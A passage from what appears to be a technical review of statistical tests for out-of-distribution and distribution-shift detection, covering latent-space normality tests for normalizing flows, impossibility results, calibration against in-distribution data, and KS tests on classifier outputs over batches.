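A goodness-of-fit test uses all the coordinates of a latent vector, whereas the typicality test uses one number. Bomatter and colleagues justify the test by showing that, if the flow $T$ is perfect, the latent vector $Z = T^{-1}(X)$ follows $N(0,I)$, the distribution of $D$ independent standard normal numbers, if and only if $X$ follows the training distribution. The "only if" direction holds because $X = T(Z)$ and a perfect $T$ turns standard normal noise into the training distribution.

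Zhang, Liu and colleagues add that the size of the difference carries over as well. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of in-distribution and OOD data. Moving from images to latent vectors multiplies both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels in their ratio:

$$\frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)} = \frac{p_Z(z)}{q_Z(z)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it is the same in both spaces. If house numbers as a population are far from CIFAR-10 photographs, their latent vectors are equally far from those of the photographs. This is true whatever densities the flow gives house numbers, and it explains why sampling from the flow never produces a house number.

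Real flows are imperfect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues handle this with the triangle inequality, which holds for some measures of difference $d$ (though not for KL divergence):

$$d(q_Z, N) \ge d(q_Z, p_Z) - d(p_Z, N).$$

If OOD data are far from in-distribution data and the flow fits well, the OOD latent vectors must be far from $N(0,I)$. This distance can be measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the two populations never produce the same image, the distance between them is 1, and if the flow fits to within 0.1, the OOD latent vectors are at least 0.9 away from $N(0,I)$.

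In high dimensions, though, a fit within 0.1 is a very strict requirement. If in-distribution latent vectors have 3,072 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, their total variation distance from $N(0,I)$ is about 0.94. The inequality then guarantees only that the OOD vectors are at a distance of at least 0.06, though they may well be much further away.

Nor does a large misfit have to be of a kind that KS or AD can detect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues split the KL divergence into two parts:

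$$\mathrm{KL}(q_Z \,\Vert\, N(0,I)) = \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(q_Z \,\Big\Vert\, \prod_i q_i\Bigr) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\Vert\, N(0,1)),$$

where $q_i$ is the distribution of coordinate $i$. The sum on the right measures how far each coordinate is from a bell curve, and the term before it measures dependence between coordinates. The equivalence guarantees only that the total is above zero. If all of it is dependence, a group test on one coordinate at a time has no power.

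### From populations to single inputs

The equivalence is about distributions, and a single input does not have one. If a camera begins to send only images of frogs to a network trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a group test with enough images could detect the large change in distribution. But the training distribution could have produced each of these images, and frogs make up a tenth of it. A single-input test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent can therefore flag at most half of the frogs, and an ordinary test will probably flag far fewer.

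AD checks whether the histogram of a single input's latent coordinates resembles a bell curve. With a perfect flow, in-distribution inputs pass 95 per cent of the time, but this does not imply that an OOD input will fail.

A rotation of the latent space shows how large this gap is. The density of $N(0,I)$ depends only on the length of $z$, so rotating a standard normal vector leaves its distribution unchanged. Suppose a perfect flow maps each input to $z$, and we add a rotation $R$ so that the input maps to $Rz$ instead. The new flow is also perfect, and because a rotation does not stretch space, it gives every input the same density as before. We therefore cannot choose between the two flows by their likelihood on the training data. But KS and AD use the coordinates of the latent vector, which the rotation changes.

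Suppose that under the original flow some input has the latent vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Its length is $\sqrt{D}$, exactly the typical radius, and any test based on length passes it. All its coordinates are equal, so the AD formula reduces to

$$A^2 = -D - D\,[\ln \Phi(1) + \ln(1-\Phi(1))] \approx 1.014\,D,$$

which is about 3,114 for $D = 3072$, against a critical value of 2.49. Now consider a vector whose coordinates are evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution, rescaled very slightly to have length $\sqrt{D}$. Its histogram is almost a perfect bell curve, and its AD statistic is close to zero. Both vectors lie on the same sphere, so some rotation carries the all-ones vector to the bell-curve vector. With that rotation added to the flow, the same image passes easily. Another rotation would make an ordinary photograph fail just as badly.

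A random rotation sends any fixed vector of length $\sqrt{D}$ to a random point on the sphere of that radius, whose coordinates behave almost exactly like independent standard normal numbers. AD then rejects slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, whatever the image shows. So when an OOD input has a latent vector of typical length, AD's ability to flag it comes entirely from the coordinates training happened to settle on.

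Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general argument of this kind. They propose that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not change when a continuous invertible map is applied to the data, since the map loses no information. Density-based detection violates this principle. For example, passing a continuous variable through its own distribution function makes it uniform between 0 and 1. Every point then has density 1, so none stands out as unusual by its density.

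Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, for any inlier and any outlier, there is a continuous invertible map that exchanges the densities of the two points but leaves the overall distribution, such as $N(0,I)$, unchanged. The map is built mainly from a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from a centre. Unlike an ordinary rotation about the origin, this map can change the length of a latent vector, so a test of latent length is no safer than AD. They conclude that a detector needs explicit prior knowledge of what should count as an anomaly.

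### What a detector has to assume

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no single-input detector works against every OOD distribution, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution. Any detector reduces an input to a score, and in practice many different inputs share the same score. An OOD distribution can therefore produce each score exactly as often as the training distribution does, but assign different probabilities to the inputs that share that score. The detector can't distinguish the two distributions by their scores, so its power equals its false positive rate at every threshold.

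In one illustration, the training distribution is a two-dimensional standard normal and the score is the log density. Moving every point onto the diagonal while keeping its distance from the origin leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, although the points now form a line. Because AD ignores the order of the coordinates, it likewise fails to detect the OOD distribution produced by sorting the coordinates of each in-distribution latent vector and decoding the results.

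Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) show in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* that a test on a batch of $m$ inputs gains power as $m$ grows. They measure the difference between the distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The power of their test approaches 1 if $\sqrt{m}$ times this distance grows without limit, but is no better than the false positive rate if that product shrinks to zero. The $\sqrt{m}$ is realistic for a single feature, but for whole images the sampling error of the Wasserstein distance shrinks much more slowly as $m$ grows.

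Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also reject the typical-set explanation of why likelihood failed. That explanation assumes that house numbers have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution but are never drawn from it. If so, the two populations overlap, and even a perfect model could not always tell them apart. A wrong model could do better than the right one. The researchers showed this by treating one trained Glow as the true distribution and briefly training a second Glow on its samples. In detecting celebrity faces, the second model's density had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

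They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For 100 flips of a biased coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads, the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads and leaves out the sequence of 100 heads. But the all-heads sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, so swapping it for one of those gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

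Their own explanation is model error. They find it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 would never yield a house number, even in an infinite sample, which would make the true density of house numbers zero and the model's density wrong. A small error is enough to make OOD images more probable than in-distribution ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely in-distribution images and 10,000 OOD images, and the model moves 1 per cent of the probability from the first set to the second. Each OOD image then has probability $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ of each in-distribution image. The average log-likelihood of in-distribution data falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With just 100 OOD images, moving one ten-thousandth of the probability is enough to make each of them more probable than an in-distribution image, and the model would generate an OOD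 image only once in 10,000 samples. Smooth pictures such as house numbers plausibly form a much smaller set than textured photographs.

They acknowledge that the assumption that the two populations never overlap is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh object that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions. The dispute matters for latent tests because a flow that maps the whole latent space onto the whole image space gives every image a positive density. If house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, no such flow can match that distribution exactly, and their latent vectors depend on how the trained network extrapolates.

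*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes most of how a flow extrapolates to OOD data to its architecture and training procedure. The paper studies flows built from coupling layers, which leave some pixels unchanged and use them to shift and rescale the others. These layers mostly learn to predict a pixel from its neighbours. The prediction works about as well on unfamiliar images, so those images get high densities too. The flows could separate two datasets when trained explicitly to do so. Narrowing the small networks inside the coupling layers also improved detection.

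The same study gives a reason to expect latent tests to work in practice. When a flow trained on clothing received a handwritten digit, the digit's outline remained recognisable in the latent vector. A randomly rotated flow would have scrambled it. In trained flows, the latent coordinates still correspond to positions in the image, and structure that the flow has failed to model tends to remain in them instead of becoming independent noise. A camera is also unlikely to produce images whose latent coordinates happen to be sorted. The impossibility result still holds, but the distributions that defeat a given test may be rare in deployment, though only experiments can establish whether they are.

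Bomatter and colleagues also must make an assumption to analyze missed detections. They assume that OOD latent vectors are Gaussian with the wrong standard deviation. A rotation leaves that distribution unchanged, so the difficulty does not arise in their analysis.

### Fit to the model and fit to the data

*Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two null hypotheses that are easy to confuse. In an ordinary goodness-of-fit test, the null hypothesis is that $X$ comes from the model, $X \sim P_{\text{model}}$. In OOD detection, it is that $X$ comes from the source of the training data, $X \sim P_{\text{data}}$. Both tests can use the same statistic, but its distribution under the two null hypotheses differs unless the model is perfect.

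Images sampled from a flow have exactly standard normal latent vectors, however poor the flow is, because the flow makes images by transforming standard normal vectors. The printed critical values of KS and AD are therefore correct for samples from the model, though not for real in-distribution images. Shchur and colleagues found the same discrepancy in sequences of events in time. Their statistic was distributed differently on real earthquake sequences than on sequences sampled from the model they had fitted to them.

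For example, one test of latent length scores an input by $\bigl\lvert \lVert z \rVert - \sqrt{D} \bigr\rvert$ and flags high scores. Suppose again that in-distribution coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.05. Ordinary images then have latent lengths around 58.2, with a standard deviation of 0.74, and score about 2.8. An OOD image with a length of 55.4 scores zero, which is the best possible fit under this test.

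Setting the threshold from in-distribution data corrects the false positive rate but solves only part of this problem. The 5 per cent threshold on the score would be about 4.0, so the test would flag lengths below 51.4 or above 59.4. An input with a length of 53 would pass, even though it is seven standard deviations below the in-distribution average, because the score measures distance from 55.4 rather than from that average.

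Shchur and colleagues recommend taking the whole null distribution from in-distribution data and using both of its tails. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the statistic, here simply $\lVert z \rVert$, on $n$ in-distribution inputs, and let $s$ be its value on the new one. A two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\min\left\{ \frac{1 + \#\{s_i \le s\}}{n+1},\; \frac{1 + \#\{s_i \ge s\}}{n+1} \right\},$$

where $\#$ counts the inputs that satisfy the condition. By the same ranking argument as for any calibration set, an in-distribution input makes each fraction fall to $\alpha/2$ or below with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$. The test also flags the length of 53 without difficulty. The $n$ inputs should be held out from training, since a flow can fit its own training images better than new ones.

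This also explains why Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test worked markedly better when they estimated $H$ from training images than from model samples, even though model samples are the natural choice in theory. Estimating $H$ from training images centres the test where the in-distribution scores actually are.

AD has a similar weakness, because it measures distance from an exact Gaussian. An OOD input can have a more Gaussian latent vector than ordinary images do, and a test that flags only high AD values will miss it. Flagging unusually low values too helps. Another option is to replace $\Phi$ in the AD formula with the distribution function of latent coordinates pooled from in-distribution images.

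When the null distribution is taken from real data, a rejection at the 5 per cent level means that at most 5 per cent of in-distribution inputs would give so extreme a value. That 5 per cent is not the probability that the input is in-distribution. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD and the test catches 90 per cent of those. Then 100,000 inputs produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged inputs are OOD.

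The 5 per cent is also an average over all in-distribution inputs, so some kinds of input can fail much more often than others. Bomatter and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs with large patches of constant background were among the images with the most extreme AD values. Their flow did not turn these patches into Gaussian noise, so they remained visible in the latent vectors. The AD values correctly indicated that these vectors were not Gaussian, but the photographs still came from the training distribution.

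## Measurements of whether features and logits are Gaussian

Ordinary training does not force a classifier's features or logits to be Gaussian, but many detectors treat them as Gaussian. An early example, *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022), modelled each layer's features as Gaussian within each class, with separate class means and no correlation between features. This gave a simple formula for the distance between an input and the training data. A normality test on such features can detect out-of-distribution inputs only if in-distribution inputs pass it or fail it by a stable amount.

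The restriction to one class at a time matters because mixing classes can change the shape of a logit's distribution. Suppose the frog logit averages 10 on pictures of frogs and 0 on all other pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Even if the logit is normally distributed within each group, it has two separate peaks across a mixed batch, and any normality test would reject normality given enough images. A measurement of normality is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

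### Logits of a Bayesian network

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested the logits of a Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Running an image through it 500 times, with newly drawn weights each time, gives 500 slightly different logit vectors. The spread among them comes from uncertainty about the weights, not from differences between images.

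For each digit, the researchers pooled the correct class's logit over 1,000 images, which gave 500,000 values, and ran a Shapiro-Wilk test on 5,000 of them. The test rejected normality for all ten digits, with p-values below $5 \times 10^{-5}$, though some of the distributions were close to normal. The test statistic was 0.9984 for the digit 0 and 0.9830 for the digit 6, compared with about 0.9996 for a typical normal sample of this size. For a sample of 500 values, the 5 per cent threshold is about 0.994, so a logit as close to normal as that of the digit 0 would usually pass. The 5,000 values include about five from each image, so they are not independent and the p-values are too small.

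When each image was tested separately, the correct class's logit passed for only 2 of the 1,000 images. Raina and Schmah also tested all ten logits together with the Henze-Zirkler test, which compares a sample of vectors with a multivariate normal distribution. They used 3,000 draws per image, and every image failed. Each logit taken alone was consistent with a single peak. A clustering check suggested that the ten logits together might form more than one cluster for most images, but this is weak evidence because the clustering method divides any sample into the requested number of clusters.

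The logits were still useful for detection. Raina and Schmah averaged each image's 500 logit vectors and flagged the image if its largest average logit was low. With 5,000 training images, this reached an AUROC of 0.98 against pictures of clothing. Comparing the full distributions of logits did not separate the two kinds of image well. Most of the signal was in the mean, which a normality test discards if it standardizes each sample.

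### Embeddings of video frames

Embeddings, the vectors of features that an encoder network produces to summarise its inputs, fit the normal distribution much more closely. Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, passed frames of real videos through DINOv3, an image encoder that turns each frame into 1,024 features. They drew 40 groups of 250 embeddings and tested each feature separately in each group, so each sample contained one feature's values across 250 frames. They used AD and the D'Agostino-Pearson test, which combines skewness and kurtosis much as Jarque-Bera does.

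A feature passed the AD test if its statistic, averaged over the 40 groups, was below 0.752, the 5 per cent critical value when the mean and variance are estimated from the sample. Applying this value to an average makes the test lenient, because the statistic averages about 0.384 for exactly normal data, and the mean of 40 such values practically never reaches 0.752. The other criterion, an average p-value above 0.05, is even more lenient. A feature with p-values near zero in 35 groups and 0.5 in the other five would pass with an average of 0.06.

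| Sample | Average AD | Features passing AD | Average D'Agostino-Pearson p-value | Features passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame embeddings | 0.475 | 96.3% | 0.393 | 99.2% |
| Frame embeddings, whitened | 0.503 | 98.2% | 0.321 | 99.3% |
| Differences between consecutive frames | 3.399 | 0% | 0.009 | 0% |
| Differences, scaled to length 1 | 0.413 | 98.4% | 0.475 | 99.9% |
| Differences, scaled and whitened | 0.412 | 99.6% | 0.465 | 100% |
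| *Exactly normal data* | *0.384* | *about 100%* | *0.5* | *about 100%* |

Whitening linearly transforms features so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and no two are correlated. For frame embeddings, it raised the share of features that passed but slightly worsened the average fit on both tests.

An average AD statistic of 0.475 is only 0.09 above the value for exactly normal data, so the frame features are close to normal. But the part of the statistic due to misfit grows in proportion to the sample size. With one frame from each of the roughly 34,000 videos in the calibration set, the average would be around 12 or 13, and most of the features that pass with 250 frames would probably fail.

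The raw differences between frames fail because some videos contain much more motion than others, so the differences vary widely in length. A mixture of normal distributions with different standard deviations has heavy tails. Dividing each difference by its length removes this variation. According to the Maxwell-Poincaré lemma, if a unit vector points in a uniformly random direction in $d$ dimensions, each of its coordinates multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$ approaches a standard normal distribution as $d$ grows. Ben Hayun and colleagues cite a bound that puts the total variation distance between the two distributions below 0.008 for $d = 1024$. Any set of vectors with evenly spread directions would look equally normal, regardless of what the videos show.

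The detector, STALL, uses normality to justify a likelihood score. If a whitened embedding $y$ follows $N(0,I)$, its log density is

$$\ell(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d\log 2\pi + \lVert y \rVert^2\right),$$

so long vectors are unlikely ones. STALL computes this score for every frame and for every scaled difference between frames. It takes the highest frame score and the lowest difference score, converts each to a percentile among real videos and averages the two. A low result suggests a generated video. The AUROC averaged 0.82 over three benchmarks, compared with at most 0.64 for the other detectors that needed no training on generated videos.

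The percentiles come from real videos, so a departure from normality does not change the false positive rate. It only makes length a less reliable measure of how unusual a video is. A normality test on the features would probably have failed to detect generated videos, because the histograms that Ben Hayun and colleagues plotted show that the features of generated frames were also close to normal, with slightly different means and variances from those of real frames.

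### Encoders trained to pass a normality test

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, made normality a goal of training. LeJEPA trains an image encoder without labels by making the embeddings of different views of an image, such as random crops, agree. They would also agree if every image had the same embedding, so a second term in the training objective, called SIGReg, pushes the embeddings in each batch towards $N(0,I)$, an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a fixed total variance, an isotropic Gaussian minimises the bias of certain simple predictors later trained on the embeddings, when the task is not known in advance.

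SIGReg tests whether embeddings follow $N(0,I)$ by testing their one-dimensional projections. It draws random unit vectors $a$, 256 by default in the published code, and projects every embedding $u_i$ in the batch onto each, giving numbers $a^\top u_i$. It then tests each vector's set of numbers against the standard normal distribution and averages the statistics. The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies this, because a vector follows $N(0,I)$ exactly when all its one-dimensional projections are standard normal. Testing projections can also detect non-normality that testing each feature separately misses. Balestriero and LeCun constructed a distribution with two uncorrelated features, each standard normal, whose points form an X. Its projection in a suitable direction is clearly not normal.

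The one-dimensional test is the Epps-Pulley test. For numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it computes

$$EP = n\int \left\lvert \hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2} \right\rvert^2 w(t)\,dt, \qquad \hat\varphi(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{itx_j}.$$

Here $\hat\varphi$ is the sample's characteristic function, which averages a wave of frequency $t$ over the sample points. The characteristic function of a standard normal distribution is $e^{-t^2/2}$. The weight $w$ keeps the integral finite.

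Balestriero and LeCun preferred Epps-Pulley to AD and Cramér-von Mises because it is easier to train with. The other two require sorting, which is not differentiable and forces the processors that share a batch to coordinate. Epps-Pulley needs only averages, which are easy to combine across processors, and its gradient is bounded for any data. They rejected KS because it depends only on the largest gap, so most numbers receive no gradient. They also rejected moment tests such as Jarque-Bera, because a finite set of moments does not determine a distribution and high moments make training unstable.

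These advantages do not make Epps-Pulley a better detector, because a deployed detector computes no gradients and sorting takes almost no time. Epps-Pulley also has a weakness related to its bounded gradient: no single coordinate can change the statistic much, however extreme it is. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of a vector's 3,072 coordinates are at +6. With the weight $e^{-t^2/2}$ from LeJEPA's published code, this misfit adds about 1.2 to an Epps-Pulley statistic that averages 1.06 under the null hypothesis, while it adds 6.1 to an AD statistic that averages 1. Moving the outlying coordinates to +600 would not increase the Epps-Pulley statistic any further.

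### Projected tests and a wrong covariance

LeJEPA's features turn out not to be isotropic. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, trained an encoder with 64-dimensional embeddings on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They measured the participation ratio of its covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$PR = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

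which counts the directions over which the variance effectively spreads. An isotropic distribution in 64 dimensions has a ratio of 64. On 10,000 validation images, the encoder reached 22.6 after 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and only 40.0 after 200.

The explanation starts with a single projection. Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian but occupy only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, with the total variance still equal to $d$. Along a random direction $a$, the projections are normal with variance $a^\top\Sigma a$. This variance averages 1 and differs between directions with variance

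$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

For $d = 64$ and $r = 48$, its standard deviation is 0.10. But the sample variance of 256 standard normal draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/256}$, or 0.09, so a single projection can hardly distinguish a missing quarter of the dimensions from sampling noise.

Adding projections does not change the expected value of the averaged statistic, because every projection uses the same 256 embeddings. A larger batch helps because the misfit grows relative to the noise. With the published weight, Das and Chaudhari's formula implies that losing 16 of the 64 dimensions raises the expected statistic by about 29 per cent at a batch size of 256 and more than doubles it at 1,024. For a fixed ratio $r/d$, the effect is proportional to $1/d$.

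Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) helped explain the dependence on dimension in *KERJEPA* by proving that the regulariser, averaged over all directions, equals a kernel-based distance between distributions. The kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$. For large $d$ it is close to $(1 + 2\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2/d)^{-1/2}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. Two independent standard normal vectors nearly always have a squared distance close to $2d$, so the kernel gives almost every pair nearly the same score. The statistic has to detect a wrong covariance from small deviations around that score.

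Das and Chaudhari also searched for batches that the test would wrongly accept. They restricted 256 embeddings to a subspace and adjusted them to make SIGReg as small as possible. When the subspace had 48 of the 64 dimensions, the Epps-Pulley test accepted every batch, and the statistics were lower than for any of 1,000 truly Gaussian batches. With 32 dimensions, it accepted 90 per cent. Optimised points can be spread more evenly than random ones, which lowers the statistic and offsets the effect of the missing dimensions. Training an encoder with SIGReg also optimises its embeddings to lower the statistic. Out-of-distribution inputs are not optimised against a detector, so a projected test would probably detect an equally wrong covariance in them more often.

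The test is just as insensitive to repeated inputs. If a share $p$ of the embeddings in a batch each have one duplicate in that batch, the expected statistic is multiplied by $1 + p$, whatever the batch size or the number of projections. One duplicated pair among 256 images raises the expected statistic by 0.8 per cent.

A stronger test would not make LeJEPA's features exactly Gaussian either, because the two parts of its objective conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the term that makes different views of an image agree penalises disagreement in proportion to the squared length, so training gives shorter embeddings to ambiguous images, whose views disagree more. Das and Chaudhari added a penalty to their own regulariser to enforce independence. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 79.98 per cent with the penalty and 81.00 per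 cent without it, compared with 78.92 per cent for SIGReg. They also point out that the argument for isotropy concerns the worst possible task, while natural tasks have structure that anisotropic features can use.

### Fixed and empirical references

Even so, Das and Chaudhari use a fixed reference for detection. PolarReg, their replacement for SIGReg, fits embedding lengths to $\chi_d$, the distribution of the length of a standard normal vector, and fits the angles between embeddings to those between random directions. The detector flags an image if its embedding is shorter than a chosen quantile of $\chi_d$, so it needs no calibration set. With an encoder trained on ImageNet, they obtained AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.95 against galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. The AUROC was 0.99 for detecting images in which every 8 by 8 block of pixels had been replaced with its average. The detector missed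 mild blur and changes of contrast, which the encoder was trained to ignore.

These results show that length is informative, but not that the lengths follow the fixed reference distribution $\chi_d$. AUROC depends only on how the lengths rank, so it would be the same if every embedding were 10 per cent longer. That change would, however, greatly alter the share of in-distribution images below a given quantile of $\chi_d$. The regulariser also fits the embedding lengths of augmented training images, and those of new images may differ.

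LeJEPA's covariance shows how large the error from a fixed reference can be. The squared length of a 64-dimensional standard normal vector has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 11.3. If the embeddings are Gaussian with the same mean squared length but a participation ratio of 40, the standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{2 \times 64^2/40}$, or 14.3. A two-sided test of length with a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent would then flag about 12 per cent of in-distribution images, even though the encoder was trained to match the reference.

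Stored in-distribution values avoid this error. Their sampling noise shrinks as more values are stored, whereas the misfit of a Gaussian formula doesn't shrink with more data. Stored values are the only reasonable reference for the MNIST logits. For the video features, a Gaussian with mean and standard deviation estimated from calibration data would be adequate for batches of a few hundred frames, and could give more power than a small stored sample. With larger batches, or many features tested at once, at least the threshold should come from in-distribution data. STALL takes this approach, computing its scores with a Gaussian formula and interpreting them using real videos.

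## Experiments on batches of classifier outputs

Stored in-distribution values make a group test possible with any classifier, whatever the shape of its outputs. Most experiments use the softmax outputs, one probability per class, and follow the same steps:

1. Run a reference set of held-out in-distribution inputs through the trained classifier and store its outputs. With ten classes, this gives ten lists of numbers.
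2. Run the new batch through the same classifier to get ten more lists.
3. Compare the two lists for each class with a two-sample KS test, which gives ten p-values.
4. Reject if the smallest p-value is below a threshold that allows for the number of tests.

The threshold has to be stricter than usual because each of the ten tests could raise a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each ran at the 5 per cent level, the probability that at least one would reject an in-distribution batch would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten runs at 0.005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false positive rate is at most $10 \times 0.005$, or 5 per cent. This bound holds even when the outputs are dependent, as softmax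 outputs are because they always add up to 1. The correction does reduce power. The false positive rate would be 4.9 per cent with ten independent outputs, but only 0.5 per cent with ten identical ones.

When a batch of 100 is compared with 1,000 stored values, correcting for ten outputs raises the gap needed for a rejection from 0.142 to about 0.182. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each test uses a significance level of 0.00005 and the gap needed is about 0.24. If the reference set is large, the batch must be about 1.6 times as big to offset the correction for ten outputs, and 2.9 times as big for 1,000.

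### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced the idea of testing outputs instead of inputs in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They called it black-box shift detection because it uses only the classifier's outputs and works with any kind of classifier. In their example, a pneumonia classifier flags 0.1 per cent of chest X-rays for several months and then 5 per cent in one week of January. Because the classifier is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

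They proved a guarantee for label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Let $p$ be the old distribution, $q$ the new one, $y$ the true class and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. Then

$$q(\hat{y} = i) = \sum_j p(\hat{y} = i \mid y = j)\, q(y = j).$$

The conditional probabilities on the right form a matrix that label shift leaves unchanged. If this matrix is invertible, different class proportions always produce different proportions of predictions. The distribution of predictions therefore changes if and only if the distribution of classes does, provided that the training data included every class. This holds even if the classifier is quite inaccurate, as long as the matrix is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the classifier treats cats and dogs exactly alike, so that replacing some dogs with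 cats doesn't change the distribution of its predictions.

Lipton and colleagues named KS, AD and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as suitable tests. MMD compares whole vectors by checking whether two inputs from the same sample are more alike on average than two inputs from different samples. Lipton and colleagues' argument extends to softmax outputs, with the average output for each class replacing the conditional probabilities. The mean of at least one output must then change under label shift, so testing the outputs one at a time is sufficient to detect the shift, given enough data. There is no such guarantee for other kinds of shift, such as a new camera or a new kind of object.

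### The founding comparison

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested the method on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, shifting the test data in several ways. They added random noise or combined rotations, translations and zooms, each at three strengths. They also made tiny adversarial changes designed to mislead the classifier, and removed images of one class. Most shifts affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images. Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and each experiment ran on five random splits of the data, with a significance level of 5 per cent.

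Some competing methods ran KS tests on raw pixels or on compressed versions of the image. Others applied MMD to the same numbers, and MMD worked best on the output of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images) with untrained, random weights. Another method used a chi-squared test to compare the counts of predicted classes. Another trained a domain classifier on half the data to tell reference images from new ones, then used a binomial test to check whether it beat guessing on the other half. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected.

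| Method | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 19 | 47 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS on raw pixels | 3 | 26 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 20 | 40 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 3 | 12 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 11 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Applying KS tests to softmax outputs was the best method overall. Rabanser and colleagues had not expected separate KS tests to compete with MMD, because the Bonferroni correction is so conservative. The difference between the first and fourth rows shows how much information the classifier's confidence provides beyond its predicted class.

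The averages depend on the mix of shifts, and the strength of the shift made a large difference. The next table breaks down the results for KS on softmax outputs.

| Shift | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Medium | 14 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Large | 32 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| 10 per cent of images altered | 11 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50 per cent altered | 14 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
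| All altered | 26 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

The easiest case to detect was a batch containing only one class, with some of the images rotated, shifted and zoomed. The test detected it every time in batches of 20 or more images. The hardest case was the weakest noise, which the test detected only 10 per cent of the time, even in batches of 10,000 images.

Removing images of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect, although it is a pure label shift, to which the guarantee of Lipton and colleagues applies. It was detected 7 per cent of the time with 200 images, 33 per cent with 500, 40 per cent with 1,000 and 70 per cent with 10,000. The KS thresholds account for these rates. Removing one of ten classes entirely produces a gap of about 0.1 in that class's output. Against 10,000 reference images, the corrected threshold is 0.124 for a batch of 200 and 0.079 for a batch of 500, so detection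 should begin between those batch sizes. Removing half of the class produces a gap of 0.047, which is below the threshold for 1,000 images (0.057) but above the threshold for 10,000 (0.024). Removing a tenth produces a gap of 0.009, which is too small to detect even with 10,000 images. With these three levels of removal, the expected detection rates are therefore about one third at 500 images and two thirds at 10,000.

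These are old results on small images. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced part of the study with KS on each coordinate, KS on projections and MMD. In its experiments, adversarial images were the hardest to detect when they made up a small share of the batch.

### Other numbers to test

A KS test can only detect changes in the numbers it receives, and later work has found better numbers than the softmax outputs. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, kept the KS tests and the Bonferroni correction but applied them to numbers computed from inside the network. In a layer where every unit connects to every unit of the next, they multiplied each connection's weight by the value passing through it, giving a large matrix for each image that they call its activation graph. They averaged the matrices of the training images in each class and measured how far a new image's matrix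 was from each average. With ten classes, every image again yields ten numbers.

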